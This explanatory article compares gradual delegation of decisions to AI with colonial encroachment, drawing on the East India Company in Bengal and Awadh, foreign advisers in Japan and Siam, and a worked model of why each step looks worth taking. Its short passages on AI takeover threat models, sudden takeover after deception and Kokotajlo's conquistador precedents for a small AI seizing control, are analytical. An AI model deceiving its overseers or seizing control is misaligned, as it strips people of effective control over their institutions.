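# Gradual delegation of decisions to AI compared with colonial encroachment

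## What does it mean to compare delegation to AI with encroachment?

Companies, governments and armed forces are handing decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), usually one kind of decision at a time. Several writers have compared this with how some states lost their independence to colonial powers. A foreign company or government obtained a trading post, later a share of the taxes, and later still a say over the army, and war never looked like the better choice to the local ruler. The comparison is a warning that people could lose control of their own institutions while agreeing to every step. It also has obvious weak points, since software is not a foreign power and nobody signs treaties with it.

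Suppose a city employs thirty clerks to decide applications for housing benefit. The city buys software that sorts the applications so that the clerks see the simple ones first, but they still read every file. A year later, the software starts recommending whether to grant or refuse each application, with two lines of reasons. The clerks nearly always agree, and after some months the director lets each recommendation take effect after two days unless a clerk objects. Few clerks object, so in the third year the director drops the two-day wait and the software decides alone. Nobody has acted recklessly. Applicants hear back within hours instead of weeks, and the city spends less.

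Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make, whether formally or in practice. Under this definition, delegation starts earlier than it does under the office's rulebook. If the clerks sign whatever the software recommends, the software is already deciding the cases in the second year. Even the software's sorting may decide a case, if a file sits at the bottom of the pile until the applicant has lost the flat.

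By the end the city may well be running an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. The agent would ask an applicant for a missing payslip, check the reply against the tax register and send the money. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) described agents as the imminent phase of the technology, and his examples of their tasks were much larger: starting and running businesses, policing and warfare.

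Throughout, the director keeps nominal authority, which is the formal right to decide. The law names the director, and appeals go to the director's desk. Effective control is the ability to change an outcome, which includes being able to understand it, refuse it and replace whoever carries it out. A director with thirty trained clerks has effective control, but can lose much of it without any document recording the change. With four clerks left, none of whom has assessed a file from scratch in years, the director can still overrule one odd refusal, but probably cannot tell whether the refusals as a whole are sound, or run the office for a month without the software.

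Encroachment is gaining control over another party's affairs through steps that are each too small to provoke resistance. The control gained at each step has to last and make the next step easier. Resisting each step also has to look worse than accepting it. For example, a ruler who would fight for the whole treasury will not fight for the customs of one port. James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, thought freedom was abridged more often by "gradual and silent encroachments by those in power" than by "violent and sudden usurpations". (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom* takes its title from the sentence in which he said this.

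The definition doesn't require that anyone intend the result. Property lawyers use "encroachment" both when a neighbour moves the fence at night and when the roots of the neighbour's tree grow under the boundary. But the definition does require that some other party gain, and in the benefits office it is hard to say who that is. The vendor now sets the thresholds, the finance department has its savings, and the software may have no interests at all. People who draw the colonial comparison cast different parties as the coloniser, and much of their disagreement comes from that choice.

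### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The fullest argument that something like the benefits office could happen to a whole society comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their thesis is that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without any coordinated seizure of power. It consists of six claims, in this order:

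1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep the systems that way: deliberate human acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
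4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people ever did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. Economic power, for instance, buys influence over regulation, which brings in more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure their own subsistence.

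The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People exercise explicit control on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a firm or buy from its competitor. They have implicit control because they are needed. (Kulveit and colleagues call both "alignment", their word for how far a system satisfies what people want.) A government that relies on income tax has to care whether its citizens can earn, and a government with human soldiers has to consider which orders they might refuse. The thirty clerks had a little implicit control as well. If the city had adopted a rule they thought cruel, they could have worked slowly, talked to a journalist or made quiet exceptions. A city that replaces them with software saves their wages but also loses those exceptions.

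Kulveit and colleagues admit that implicit control is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has measured what happens when it disappears. Their nearest evidence is the rentier state, which lives more on oil revenue or similar income than on taxes. Such a state depends less on its citizens, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit also told CBS News, for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), that states need citizens to pay taxes and to fight, and that oil states, which rely less on their taxpayers, tend to be authoritarian. This evidence is suggestive but limited. Oil states still need people to staff their ministries and police, so they can't show what happens when a state doesn't depend on its citizens at all. And Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions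 a country starts with also seem to matter.

The thesis covers a milder and a harsher outcome. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may stay well off, or even grow richer, while losing influence over events. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because the economy no longer serves them. In government, the milder outcome would leave people sovereign in name only, much like the benefits office but on the scale of a parliament. Politicians would still pass the laws, but AI systems would advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text, explain what existing law means and carry out much of it.

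In a sudden takeover, one AI system or several acting together outmanoeuvre people within a short time, perhaps after a period of deception, and control changes hands at an identifiable moment. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such a moment, even if every system does exactly what its users ask, because competition pushes firms and states to keep replacing people with AI.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge earlier work on similar ideas. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values among the existential risks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" as machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2024 that smaller AI harms could accumulate until some triggering event brings a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* puts more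 emphasis on what people lose when nobody needs them. It argues from incentives and does not measure how much influence people have lost so far, but it proposes measures that others could use, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems.

### Who has drawn the colonial comparison

Kulveit and colleagues use a colonial example only once, to show where a people can end up rather than how they got there. They write that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with more elaborate traditional art and stronger ties between tribes, yet are marginal within modern states. Human culture might end up in the same position beside a culture produced mostly by AI systems.

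Allison Stanger, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, focuses on how encroachment happens. Her essay *The AI Raj* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, September 2025) begins in 1600, when a royal charter gave the English East India Company a monopoly on trade in the Indian Ocean. By 1765 the Company controlled the taxes of three Indian provinces, and Stanger argues that the change was so gradual that few contemporaries noticed it. She sees technology firms doing the same to today's governments, with centuries "compressed into months".

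Her main modern case is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the U.S. government cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in 2025. By her account, DOGE began with access to federal payment systems, supposedly to find waste, and within weeks its staff could reportedly alter government databases. A limited permission that grows fits the definition of encroachment, but this is a weaker example of delegation to AI, because in her account the new power went to Musk's people and no AI system took over a decision.

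The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) made the comparison in India, where the Company is part of the national history, a month before Stanger's essay. It accused large technology firms of carving the world into digital colonies for the United States and China. StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* later applied Stanger's argument to India and warned that foreign firms could hollow out the country's sovereignty from within.

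The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books on the Company, discussed the comparison in a 2026 essay for the New York Times, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted. He shares Stanger's alarm about the firms but not Stanger's reading of the charter as a strictly limited permission to trade. Dalrymple says that the charter authorised the Company from the start to found colonies and wage war, and that the Company used violence from its first voyage. If he is right, the Company's rise was much less silent than Stanger suggests, and fits the idea of encroachment less well. Dalrymple also grants that technology firms have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. He draws a more hopeful lesson than Stanger, because Britain eventually abolished the Company's rule. He thinks governments still have the instruments to break up such power and lack only "the political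 nerve to use them", as quoted by Common Dreams.

Carvalho considers a different colonial history, the cultural devastation of indigenous societies. He calls it the closest precedent for the tail risk he explores, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Many of those societies, he writes, could no longer sustain ways of producing, worshipping and living together that they had practised for thousands of years. AI could erode skills in a similar way. When a student reads that a program now beats 85% of the entrants in coding competitions, learning to code seems less worthwhile. Fewer people then become good at it, so the program outranks a larger share of the next generation without having improved, and firms use it more. Nobody extracts a concession in this account, but it still bears on effective control because people who have lost a skill cannot easily take the work back.

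Carvalho's essay does describe a sequence of concessions when it retells a cartoon. A superintelligent yogurt asks the US government for a hundred-year lease on Ohio in exchange for solving the country's problems. When the economy later collapses, it asks for supreme executive power in exchange for a rescue. Carvalho describes the pressing problem as "Humans vs Humans", so he interprets the yogurt as the economic and political elite that will come out of the AI revolution with new forms of power, though most viewers would take it for AI.

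Stanger fears the same thing. She warns of "unelected digital sovereigns", and she is troubled that one man, Musk, controls a social network and a satellite service and also has access to government data. For both of them, AI is more like the Company's ships and account books than like the Company itself. On their view, the benefits office should worry less about its software than about the vendor and the vendor's owners. That danger is serious but familiar, and states have laws for it. People also use the same history to argue that humans could lose control to the AI systems themselves, or to a process that nobody directs, but that claim needs its own evidence.

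Other colonial cases are better compared to sudden takeover. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three conquerors to argue that a small AI with modest advantages might be able to take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and he and his local allies took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Kokotajlo says that he is no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. They also differ from encroachment because the Aztecs and the Incas were defeated in war, while encroachment succeeds by never starting a fight. However, Cortés and Pizarro each ruled for a while through a captive emperor who kept his nominal authority, and that detail does carry over.

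Whoever is cast as the coloniser, the comparison has to account for four differences. The East India Company's directors wanted revenue, whereas delegation to AI may involve an adversary that wants nothing, or no adversary at all, and it is unclear whether that can count as encroachment. The Company took more than a century and a half to gain control of Bengal's taxes, while an office might go from having AI sort applications to having it decide them in three years. The faster pace could hide the loss or make people notice it. A city can apparently switch off its software, an option no Indian ruler had with a garrison, but doing so might only stop the machine without giving the director back the decisions. Finally, the applicants for housing benefit did get their answers sooner, and if people gain at every step, encroachment may not be the right word for what happens to them.

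## How did some states lose control by steps while others used foreign officials and kept it?

In 1756 the Nawab of Bengal, who governed the richest province of the Mughal empire, took Calcutta from the English East India Company in a few days. By 1793 his successor lived on an allowance from the Company, had almost no army, collected no taxes and had no authority to try criminals. The Company gained this control through two wars, several treaties and some decisions it made alone, and only part of this fits the idea of encroachment. In the following century Japan and Siam (now Thailand) also gave foreigners important work, including mints, railways and warships, but both stayed independent.

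### Bengal, 1757 to 1793

The Company started with a tax exemption, granted by a Mughal emperor in 1717, that let it trade in Bengal without customs duties for 3,000 rupees a year, as long as the goods travelled with a Company pass. Its employees also used the passes for their private trade and sold them to Indian merchants, which cost the Nawab revenue. The Company also strengthened its fort at Calcutta without his permission. In June 1756 a new Nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, attacked the town over these grievances.

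Robert Clive, one of the Company's officers, retook Calcutta in January 1757, and the Nawab signed a peace treaty in February. According to The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, he accepted that goods under English passes would pay no tax, that the Company could fortify Calcutta as it wished, and that it could coin its own gold and silver. The peace left him free to face an Afghan army threatening him from the west, but he could no longer check the Company's trade without another war.

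That war came within months. Clive conspired with Mir Jafar, a commander in the Nawab's army, and on 23 June 1757 most of that army stood aside at Plassey while Clive's 3,000 men won. Mir Jafar became Nawab on terms he had already accepted. The terms appear in *Indian Records*, a collection of treaties and letters that an anonymous compiler published in London in 1870 to support a later Nawab's claims. Mir Jafar promised the Company 10 million rupees for its losses and another 7.7 million for the inhabitants of Calcutta. He would pay for English troops whenever he called for them, build no new forts on the river below Hooghly, and never again let the French settle in his provinces. As a result, he could no longer close the river to English ships or turn for help to the French, the Company's main European rival.

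Mir Jafar couldn't pay what he had promised. In 1760 the Company's council in Calcutta replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over the revenues of three districts to maintain the Company's troops. Mir Qasim then tried to recover some independence by moving his court inland and training a new army on European lines. When the Company's men kept trading privately without paying duties, he abolished the duties for everyone so that Indian merchants could compete on the same terms. The council went to war with him in 1763 and restored Mir Jafar. The Company defeated Mir Qasim's allies, the emperor Shah Alam and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh, at Buxar in October 1764.

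The rulers of Bengal fought the Company twice, and Dalrymple's violent Company fits events through Buxar better than Stanger's silent one. The steps after Buxar are a better example of encroachment, because no Nawab took up arms against any of them.

The Nawabs lost control of their army first. Under the treaty of 1763, Mir Jafar could keep 12,000 cavalry and 12,000 infantry, and needed the council's consent for more. Before signing, he asked the Company to send him troops on request without charge, and the council agreed. Fourteen months later he signed a note for 500,000 rupees a month towards the cost of the Company's army. He died early in 1765, and the council offered his teenage son, Najm ud-Daula, protection against all his enemies. In the treaty the council described its own troops as "more to be depended on than any the Nabob can have", and cheaper. The new Nawab agreed to keep only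 the men he needed for ceremony, civil government and tax collection, which left him unable to defend his succession himself. He also agreed to employ no Europeans and to leave the chief management of his affairs to a deputy, Reza Khan, whom he could not dismiss without the council's agreement.

The Company then gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in August 1765. The historian Sirajul Islam explains in *Diwani*, an entry in Banglapedia, the national encyclopedia of Bangladesh, that a Mughal province had two chief officers. The nazim ran the civil administration, while the diwan collected the revenue and sent the emperor's share to him directly. The Nawabs had long since made the diwan their subordinate, and the emperor had received no tribute from Bengal for years. Clive proposed that Shah Alam revive the office, called the diwani, and give it to the Company in return for 2.6 million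 rupees a year.

This was an excellent bargain for the emperor until the Company stopped paying him some years later, since he received an income for a right he could not exercise. The Nawab, who had not made the grant, bore the loss. In September he signed a separate agreement to accept 5.39 million rupees a year for his government and household, and the Company kept whatever revenue was left. From then on he could raise an army or pay a clerk only with money the Company gave him.

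The allowance fell to 4.19 million rupees in 1766 and to 3.18 million in 1770, both times when a new Nawab succeeded. The agreements in *Indian Records* divide the money into one part for the household and another for guards and other retainers. The entire 1766 cut of 1.2 million rupees came from the second part. The 1770 agreement was to be "inviolably observed for ever", but in April 1771 the Company's directors in London, annoyed that their officials had gained so little from the succession of a child, ordered them to halve the allowance to 1.6 million.

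Historians call the years from 1765 to 1772 the Double Government, because the Nawab kept his title while the Company controlled the money. Reza Khan was deputy to both, and Banglapedia's *Reza Khan* describes him as the virtual ruler of Bengal until 1770. At first the directors defined the Company's new office of diwan narrowly. In May 1766 they wrote that it covered only the collection and disposal of revenue, and that justice, appointments and the rest of civil administration remained with the Nawab and his ministers. This fairly described the Nawab's nominal authority, but his actual control depended on the money and soldiers that the Company now had.

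The deputy, Reza Khan, also lost power in stages, which the historian Abdul Majed Khan (1966) traced in *Muhammad Reza Khan, Naib Nazim and Naib Diwan of Bengal, 1756-1775*. English supervisors entered the districts in 1769, a new Controlling Committee curtailed Reza Khan's power in 1770, and the Company arrested him in 1772. Meanwhile the Company's employees plundered the province through private trade. Islam blames the great famine of 1769–70 on the economic collapse that followed, though the rains had also failed. Even Muir (1915), who admired the empire and thought its founders had never planned it, headed one document from these years "The Bad Working of Dual Government" in *The Making of British India*.

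In 1772 the Company's directors resolved to act openly as diwan. Their new governor, Warren Hastings, dismissed Reza Khan, moved the treasury from the Nawab's capital to Calcutta and put the revenue under English officers. While the Nawabs still had something the Company wanted, it had given them something in return for each concession, usually protection or a throne. In 1772 it gave the Nawab nothing and did not need his signature, just as it had not needed it to cut his allowance the year before.

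Criminal justice was the last major power the Nawab lost. Hastings had left the criminal courts to Muslim law officers who judged in the Nawab's name. Reza Khan, who had been acquitted and restored to office, supervised them from 1775. In 1790 the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, moved the chief criminal court to Calcutta under himself and his council, and sent English judges around the districts. He abolished Reza Khan's post in 1791. In 1793 his new code of regulations closed senior offices to Indians. Banglapedia calls this a total exclusion, which is too strong, since the Company still relied on thousands of Indian clerks, policemen and junior judges. By then the Nawab could no longer punish or pardon anyone outside his own household.

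*Indian Records* disputes this date and says the Nawabs kept their judicial power until 1838–40. The Company's chief criminal court kept the old word "nizamat" in its name, which may explain the claim. Titles often outlasted the powers that went with them. The Nawab's deputies in Dhaka lost their powers in 1765, but their office survived until 1843, according to Banglapedia's *Naib Nazim*. When the Nawab of 1870 appealed to the old treaties, British officials answered that his ancestors' appointment had been "purely personal", according to a letter in the Qatar Digital Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870*. They held that even the words "for ever" had given the family no lasting right.

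### Awadh and the subsidiary alliance

The ruler of Awadh, Shuja ud-Daula, had also lost at Buxar, but Clive gave him back most of his country because he wanted a friendly state between Bengal and the powers to the west. Under the peace of 1765 (eCampusOntario, *Treaty Text*), the Company could trade duty-free throughout Awadh. Its troops would leave, except for a garrison to protect the emperor at Allahabad and another at the fort of Chunar, which the Company would hold until Shuja ud-Daula met the treaty's terms. He would pay for any Company troops he asked for. In 1768 he accepted a limit of 35,000 men on his own army.

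Ten years after the peace, Company troops were stationed permanently in Awadh, and its rulers paid for them every month. The price rose as follows.

| Year | What Awadh paid for Company troops | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 210,000 rupees a month for a brigade, about 2.5 million a year | Payable while the brigade served the ruler |
| 1775 | 260,000 rupees a month, about 3.1 million a year | A new ruler also ceded Benares |
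| 1787 | 5 million rupees a year | Cornwallis fixed a single sum for all the troops |
| 1798 | 7.6 million rupees a year | The Company had just deposed one ruler and installed another |
| 1801 | Land yielding 13.5 million rupees a year | About half the territory of Awadh |

This arrangement is called a subsidiary alliance, and Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, extended it to much of India. The ruler received protection against invasion and usually against rebellion. In return he kept a Company force in or near his capital, paid for it in cash or land, and sent away other Europeans. He dealt with foreign states only through the Resident, a Company official at his court, but formally he still governed his own people.

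The alliance weakened him mainly through its cost. He owed a fixed sum every month, but his income came with the harvests and fell in bad years, so he ran into arrears. To raise the money, he could tax his subjects more heavily, borrow, or dismiss some of his own soldiers, who now seemed an unnecessary expense alongside the Company's. If he dismissed them, he needed the Company's troops more, and the Company could ask for a higher payment. He could also settle the debt with land, but that reduced his future revenue. He never commanded the troops he was paying for. Their officers took orders from Calcutta and could use the same troops to depose him, as happened to his predecessor in 1798.

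Awadh went through nearly all of this. In the early 1780s its ruler, Asaf ud-Daula, was so far behind on his payments to the Company that, under pressure from Hastings, he seized treasure from his mother and grandmother. Saadat Ali Khan, whom the Company installed in 1798, paid more reliably. But Wellesley wanted more Company troops in Awadh and fewer of the ruler's own. He argued that Saadat Ali would not be able to afford the Company's troops for long, and demanded land instead of cash. In November 1801 Saadat Ali signed away about half his country and agreed to reduce his army to a few thousand men. This ended the subsidy and his debt. He also promised to govern the rest of Awadh in consultation with the Company's officers.

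Some rulers saw that they were losing control and tried to cheat. In southern India, the Nawab of Arcot had promised to disband his private forces once he and the Company set up a joint army. By the Company's estimate, he still had at least 20,000 men of his own in the late 1760s, and he seems to have hidden the true number. When the Company complained, he asked it to let him judge what was best for his own country. The Company still took over the government of Arcot in 1801, after his son and successor died.

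In 1817 Thomas Munro, a Company officer in Madras, described another harm. He wrote that a bad Indian ruler usually had to fear a palace revolt or a rebellion, and that a permanent British force removed that fear. The check he described is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by implicit control. A ruler who rents his army from abroad can neglect his nobles, whom he would have to keep reasonably content if he needed them to fight for him.

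The Company later used the neglect as its reason for annexing Awadh. In 1819, after the dynasty had lost half its land, the Company's governor-general encouraged the ruler to take the title of king, which raised the dynasty's nominal authority. By the 1850s the kings again had tens of thousands of soldiers, many of them badly paid and used to help collect taxes. In February 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed the kingdom for misgovernment. King Wajid Ali Shah refused to sign a treaty consenting to the annexation, but he had his guns dismounted and did not resist by force. Many of his former subjects fought in the great rebellion the following year, when the Company already held the capital.

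### Foreign experts in Japan and Siam

The government that took power in Japan in 1868 hired foreigners to teach it almost everything it wanted to learn from Europe and America. Over the following decades, national and local government hired more than 2,000 of them, perhaps 3,000, and private firms hired thousands more. The national government's foreign staff peaked at a little over 500 in the mid-1870s and was down to about 150 a decade later.

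A typical contract set out the duties and salary for a few years, after which a Japanese ministry decided whether to renew it. Johannes Ludwig Janson, a German veterinary scientist, arrived in October 1880 and taught in Tokyo until 1902 because the government extended his contract several times. Many of his students rose to important positions. The government parted with Thomas Kinder, the British director of the Osaka mint, in 1875 after years of quarrels. He had earned 1,045 yen a month when the head of the government earned 800, and salaries that high gave every ministry a reason to replace foreigners with Japanese staff.

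The Ministry of Public Works shows how the replacement worked. Itō Hirobumi and Yamao Yōzō, who had studied in Britain in the 1860s, pushed for its creation against colleagues who disagreed about its purpose. It began work in 1871 with eleven departments, including railways, lighthouses, shipyards and telegraphs, and employed many foreigners at great expense. Its teaching department opened an engineering college in 1873 under Henry Dyer, a young Scottish engineer, and the first students graduated in 1879. Japanese engineers then took over posts from foreign ones, and the government closed the ministry in 1885 after moving its work elsewhere.

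Japan could also dismiss a supplier in the middle of a deal. In 1870 the government asked Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British official in China, to raise a £1 million loan for its first railway, secured on customs revenue. It agreed to pay 12% interest, but Lay offered the bonds to investors in London at 9% and meant to keep the difference. When the government found out, it cancelled his authority and gave the business to a bank.

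Even so, Japan lost some control by treaty. Agreements from the 1850s and 1860s held most of its import duties at about 5% and exempted Western residents from the jurisdiction of its courts. The government recovered jurisdiction over foreigners only in 1899 and full control of its tariff in 1911. Undoing these two concessions took some forty years, even though Japan had its own army and a growing number of trained officials.

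Siam was weaker than Japan and lay between a British colony and a French one. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, made sure that no single country supplied all his advisers. Henry Alabaster, a former British consular official, advised him until 1884. From 1892 his general adviser was Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a lawyer and former interior minister of Belgium, which had no colony near Siam. After 1903 the general advisers were Americans. Britons advised on finance, Germans built railways, Danes officered the navy, and a French lawyer helped draft new legal codes. The ministers were Siamese, and many were the king's brothers, including Prince Damrong, who ran the interior ministry from 1892 to 1915.

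Spreading the advisers protected Siam's administration better than its territory. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way past a fort with Danish officers and threatened Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong. Four years later the king toured 14 European countries to win support for Siam's independence. He still ceded more land to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909, but no foreign power took over his taxes or ministries.

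### The Chinese Maritime Customs Service

China lost control of one of its government departments and later regained it. In 1854, after rebels drove the imperial customs officers out of Shanghai, foreign consuls and local Chinese officials agreed that foreign inspectors would assess the duties on foreign trade. The arrangement spread to other ports and became the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, a Chinese government department headed by a foreigner.

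The first head was the same Horatio Nelson Lay. In 1863 he bought China a fleet of steam warships in Britain and arranged for its British commander to obey only imperial orders that came through Lay. The court in Beijing refused the fleet and dismissed him. His successor, Robert Hart, stayed in office until 1911 and told his foreign staff that they were servants of the Chinese government. By 1895 the service had about 700 foreign and 3,500 Chinese employees. Revenue grew from about 8 million taels of silver a year in the mid-1860s to more than 20 million in the 1890s.

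For most of that time Hart's men ran an honest office but did not hold the money. They calculated the duty, and merchants paid it into banks that Chinese officials supervised. After losing a war with Japan in 1895, China borrowed heavily against the customs revenue and gave up some of its control over the service. Under a British and German loan of 1898, it promised not to alter the service's administration for the loan's 45-year life. In the same year it assured Britain that the head of the service would be British as long as Britain had the largest share of China's trade, so under that condition Beijing could replace him only with another Briton.

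When revolution broke out in October 1911, the new head, Francis Aglen, took charge of the money itself. He put it in foreign banks, where it went first to China's foreign creditors, and the government needed the consent of foreign diplomats to use what was left. The service was then rather like the Company in Bengal after 1765. But the Customs had no army, and when Beijing dismissed Aglen in early 1927 for refusing to collect a new tax, the foreign powers did not go to war to keep him. The Nationalist government that took power soon afterwards recovered the right to set tariffs and in 1929 stopped regularly hiring foreigners. The last foreign head left in 1950.

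### What separated the outcomes?

In each of these cases a ruler gave foreigners work that mattered. The table compares the terms on which they did it.

| | Who commanded the soldiers? | Who held the revenue? | Did the state train successors? | Could it change supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal after 1765 | The Company | The Company | No | No |
| Awadh after 1801 | Mostly the Company | The ruler, in the half he kept | No | No |
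| Japan | The government | The government, with tariffs limited by treaty | Yes, quickly | Yes |
| Siam | The government, with some foreign officers | The government, with tariffs limited by treaty | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Chinese customs | The government and its rivals | The government until 1911, then largely its creditors | Hardly before the 1920s | Less and less after 1898 |

Control of soldiers and revenue appears to matter most. Mir Qasim tried to become less dependent on the Company by training an army and looking for allies, but he had already given it three districts to pay for its troops, and he lost. China went for decades with few trained successors to its foreign officials and suffered little for it until creditors had a claim on the revenue. Training and a choice of suppliers seem to help a state keep control it still has, but neither was enough to win control back from an armed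 opponent.

The English supervisors who arrived in Bengal in 1769 learned how the land revenue worked from Indian officials and records, and within a few years the Company felt able to do without Reza Khan. In Japan, by contrast, foreign officials taught the Japanese and then went home. For the benefits office, this suggests asking whether the clerks are learning from the software or the software is learning from them as they work side by side.

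Geography seems a weak alternative explanation. Bengal had a river delta that ocean-going ships could enter and a land tax that could support an army. But Awadh also lost its independence, though it lay hundreds of miles inland, while Japan and Siam kept theirs even though foreign warships could reach Tokyo and Bangkok without much difficulty.

Rivalry between the great powers is a better explanation, especially for Siam. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of the central part of the country, because each preferred a weak neighbour to a strong competitor. That agreement probably did more for Siam's survival than the nationality of its advisers. However, the effects of rivalry and the choice of suppliers are hard to separate. Chulalongkorn could play one country off against another only because several were interested, and the Company excluded the French in its treaty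 with Mir Jafar. Rivalry also didn't save Egypt. After it went bankrupt in 1876, a British and a French controller jointly took charge of its finances, and in 1882 Britain occupied the country.

The rival explanation hardest to rule out is that some states were stronger to begin with. A strong state can insist on short contracts and dismiss a man like Lay, so good terms may result from control rather than cause it. Japan had a well-educated population and long experience of administration before the first foreign engineer arrived. The date also matters, because in 1765 a European company could get rich from Indian taxes, whereas by the 1870s foreign powers could often get the trade they wanted through a treaty, without the expense of governing. But Siam had little military strength and still ran its own ministries, which suggests that the terms of employment had some effect of their own.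 Five cases that differ in so many ways can't show how large that effect was.

### The selection effect

Writers who warn about encroachment tend to cite Bengal because they know how it ended. This creates a selection effect, a bias caused by how the cases are chosen. Suppose a hundred states each let a foreign company trade free of duty, and five later become its colonies while 95 stay independent. A historian who studies only the five will find a harmless-looking exemption near the start of every story, and could easily conclude that such exemptions lead to conquest. To judge the danger of a small concession, the historian needs to know what share of the states that made one were later lost, which means studying all hundred.

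Although the numbers are invented, there are real examples of forgotten cases. The English East India Company opened a trading post at Hirado in Japan in 1613, lost money on it and closed it ten years later. The Dutch traded from a small island at Nagasaki for more than two centuries under strict Japanese supervision. Siam let French troops into a fort at Bangkok in 1687, but after a palace coup the next year, Siamese forces besieged the French until they left. An observer in 1690 might well have thought Siam in more danger than Bengal, where the English had just lost a small war against the Mughals.

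The same bias affects the reassuring cases. Japan and Siam are famous for staying independent, and anyone who looks only at them will conclude that foreign advisers are safe. Any count of cases would also depend on how a loss of control is defined. Hyderabad, in southern India, signed a subsidiary treaty in 1798 and gave up territory to pay for it two years later, much as Awadh did. A list of annexations would leave Hyderabad out because its dynasty reigned until 1948, but its rulers never again had an independent army or foreign policy.

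## Why can each step be worth taking when the whole sequence is not?

The historical cases are too few to show how often small concessions end in lost control, but they raise the question of why sensible people would agree to every step of a sequence they would have refused as a whole. Writers on AI usually give one of three explanations, and often don't distinguish between them. A step may mostly harm people other than whoever takes it. It may leave whoever takes it less able to refuse the next one. Or a competitor may take the step anyway and drive out whoever refuses. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

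### Losses that fall mostly on others

Suppose ten cities of equal size run benefits offices like the one described earlier, and a city saves £12 million each time it delegates another kind of decision. Too much delegation would take the cities past a threshold, but nobody knows where it is. It might be the point at which the country has too few trained assessors for any city to rebuild its office after a failure. Crossing it would cost the ten cities £2 billion in total, and each delegation adds one percentage point to the chance that they have crossed it. The expected loss from each delegation is therefore 1% of £2 billion, or £20 million.

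A single government that ran all ten offices would refuse the first step, because it would save 12 and expect to lose 20. But each city bears only a tenth of the loss, so it accepts a step that saves it 12 for an expected loss of 2. After 50 steps, five per city, the cities have saved 600 in total against an expected loss of 1,000, with an even chance of losing either nothing or 2,000. Each city has saved 60 against an expected loss of 100, so all of them would have done better if nobody had started. Yet none of them miscalculated, since a city that held back while the other nine carried on would have saved nothing and could still expect to lose 90.

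The result is the same with two equal cities, since each would bear 10 of the 20 in losses and accept. A city acting alone would refuse only if it bore more than 60% of the loss.

| Situation | Steps the cities take | Saved | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government runs all the offices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten cities, unseen threshold | 50 | 600 | 1,000 | −400 |
| Ten cities know that the 51st step crosses the threshold | 50, then they stop | 600 | 0 | +600 |
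| Ten cities, no threshold | 50 | 600 | 0 | +600 |
| All ten sign a binding agreement to refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven sign and three carry on | 15 | 180 | 300 | −120 |

If the cities can see the threshold, they don't need an agreement. A city taking the 51st step would save 12 but lose 200, so none takes it, provided that each knows how many steps the others have taken. This protection fails when there are very many cities. With 167 equal cities, each would bear slightly less than 12 of the loss, so one of them would knowingly cross the threshold.

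If there is no threshold, the cities are right to accept, and anyone who warned them was wrong. But they may not be able to tell whether there is one. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a threshold lies somewhere in the first hundred steps, with each step equally likely, and a 50% chance that there is none. If crossing it would do visible damage at once, then after 50 harmless steps the odds that there is no threshold have risen to two to one. But any threshold must now lie in the remaining 50 steps, so the chance that the next step crosses it has also risen, from 0.5% to about 0.67%. The next step is therefore more dangerous even though the cities are more confident that there is no threshold. This result depends on assuming that any threshold is at most a hundred steps away. If every step carried the same independent risk, a clean record would be reassuring.

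Under a binding agreement to refuse, each city gives up 60 and avoids an expected loss of 100. If only seven cities sign, each of them still benefits, giving up 60 to avoid an expected loss of 70, although the other three still expose all ten to a 15% risk. However, any city that signed could gain 10 by secretly taking a step, so the agreement works only if the others can detect and punish cheating. Charging a city for each step would also work. Each step imposes an expected loss of 18 on the other nine cities combined, and a city that had to pay them that amount would no longer find a saving of 12 worthwhile.

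All these numbers are invented. Nobody knows whether delegation to AI has a threshold of this kind, or how large the loss from crossing it would be. If the expected loss per step were 10 instead of 20, the single government would accept as well, and there would be no difference to explain.

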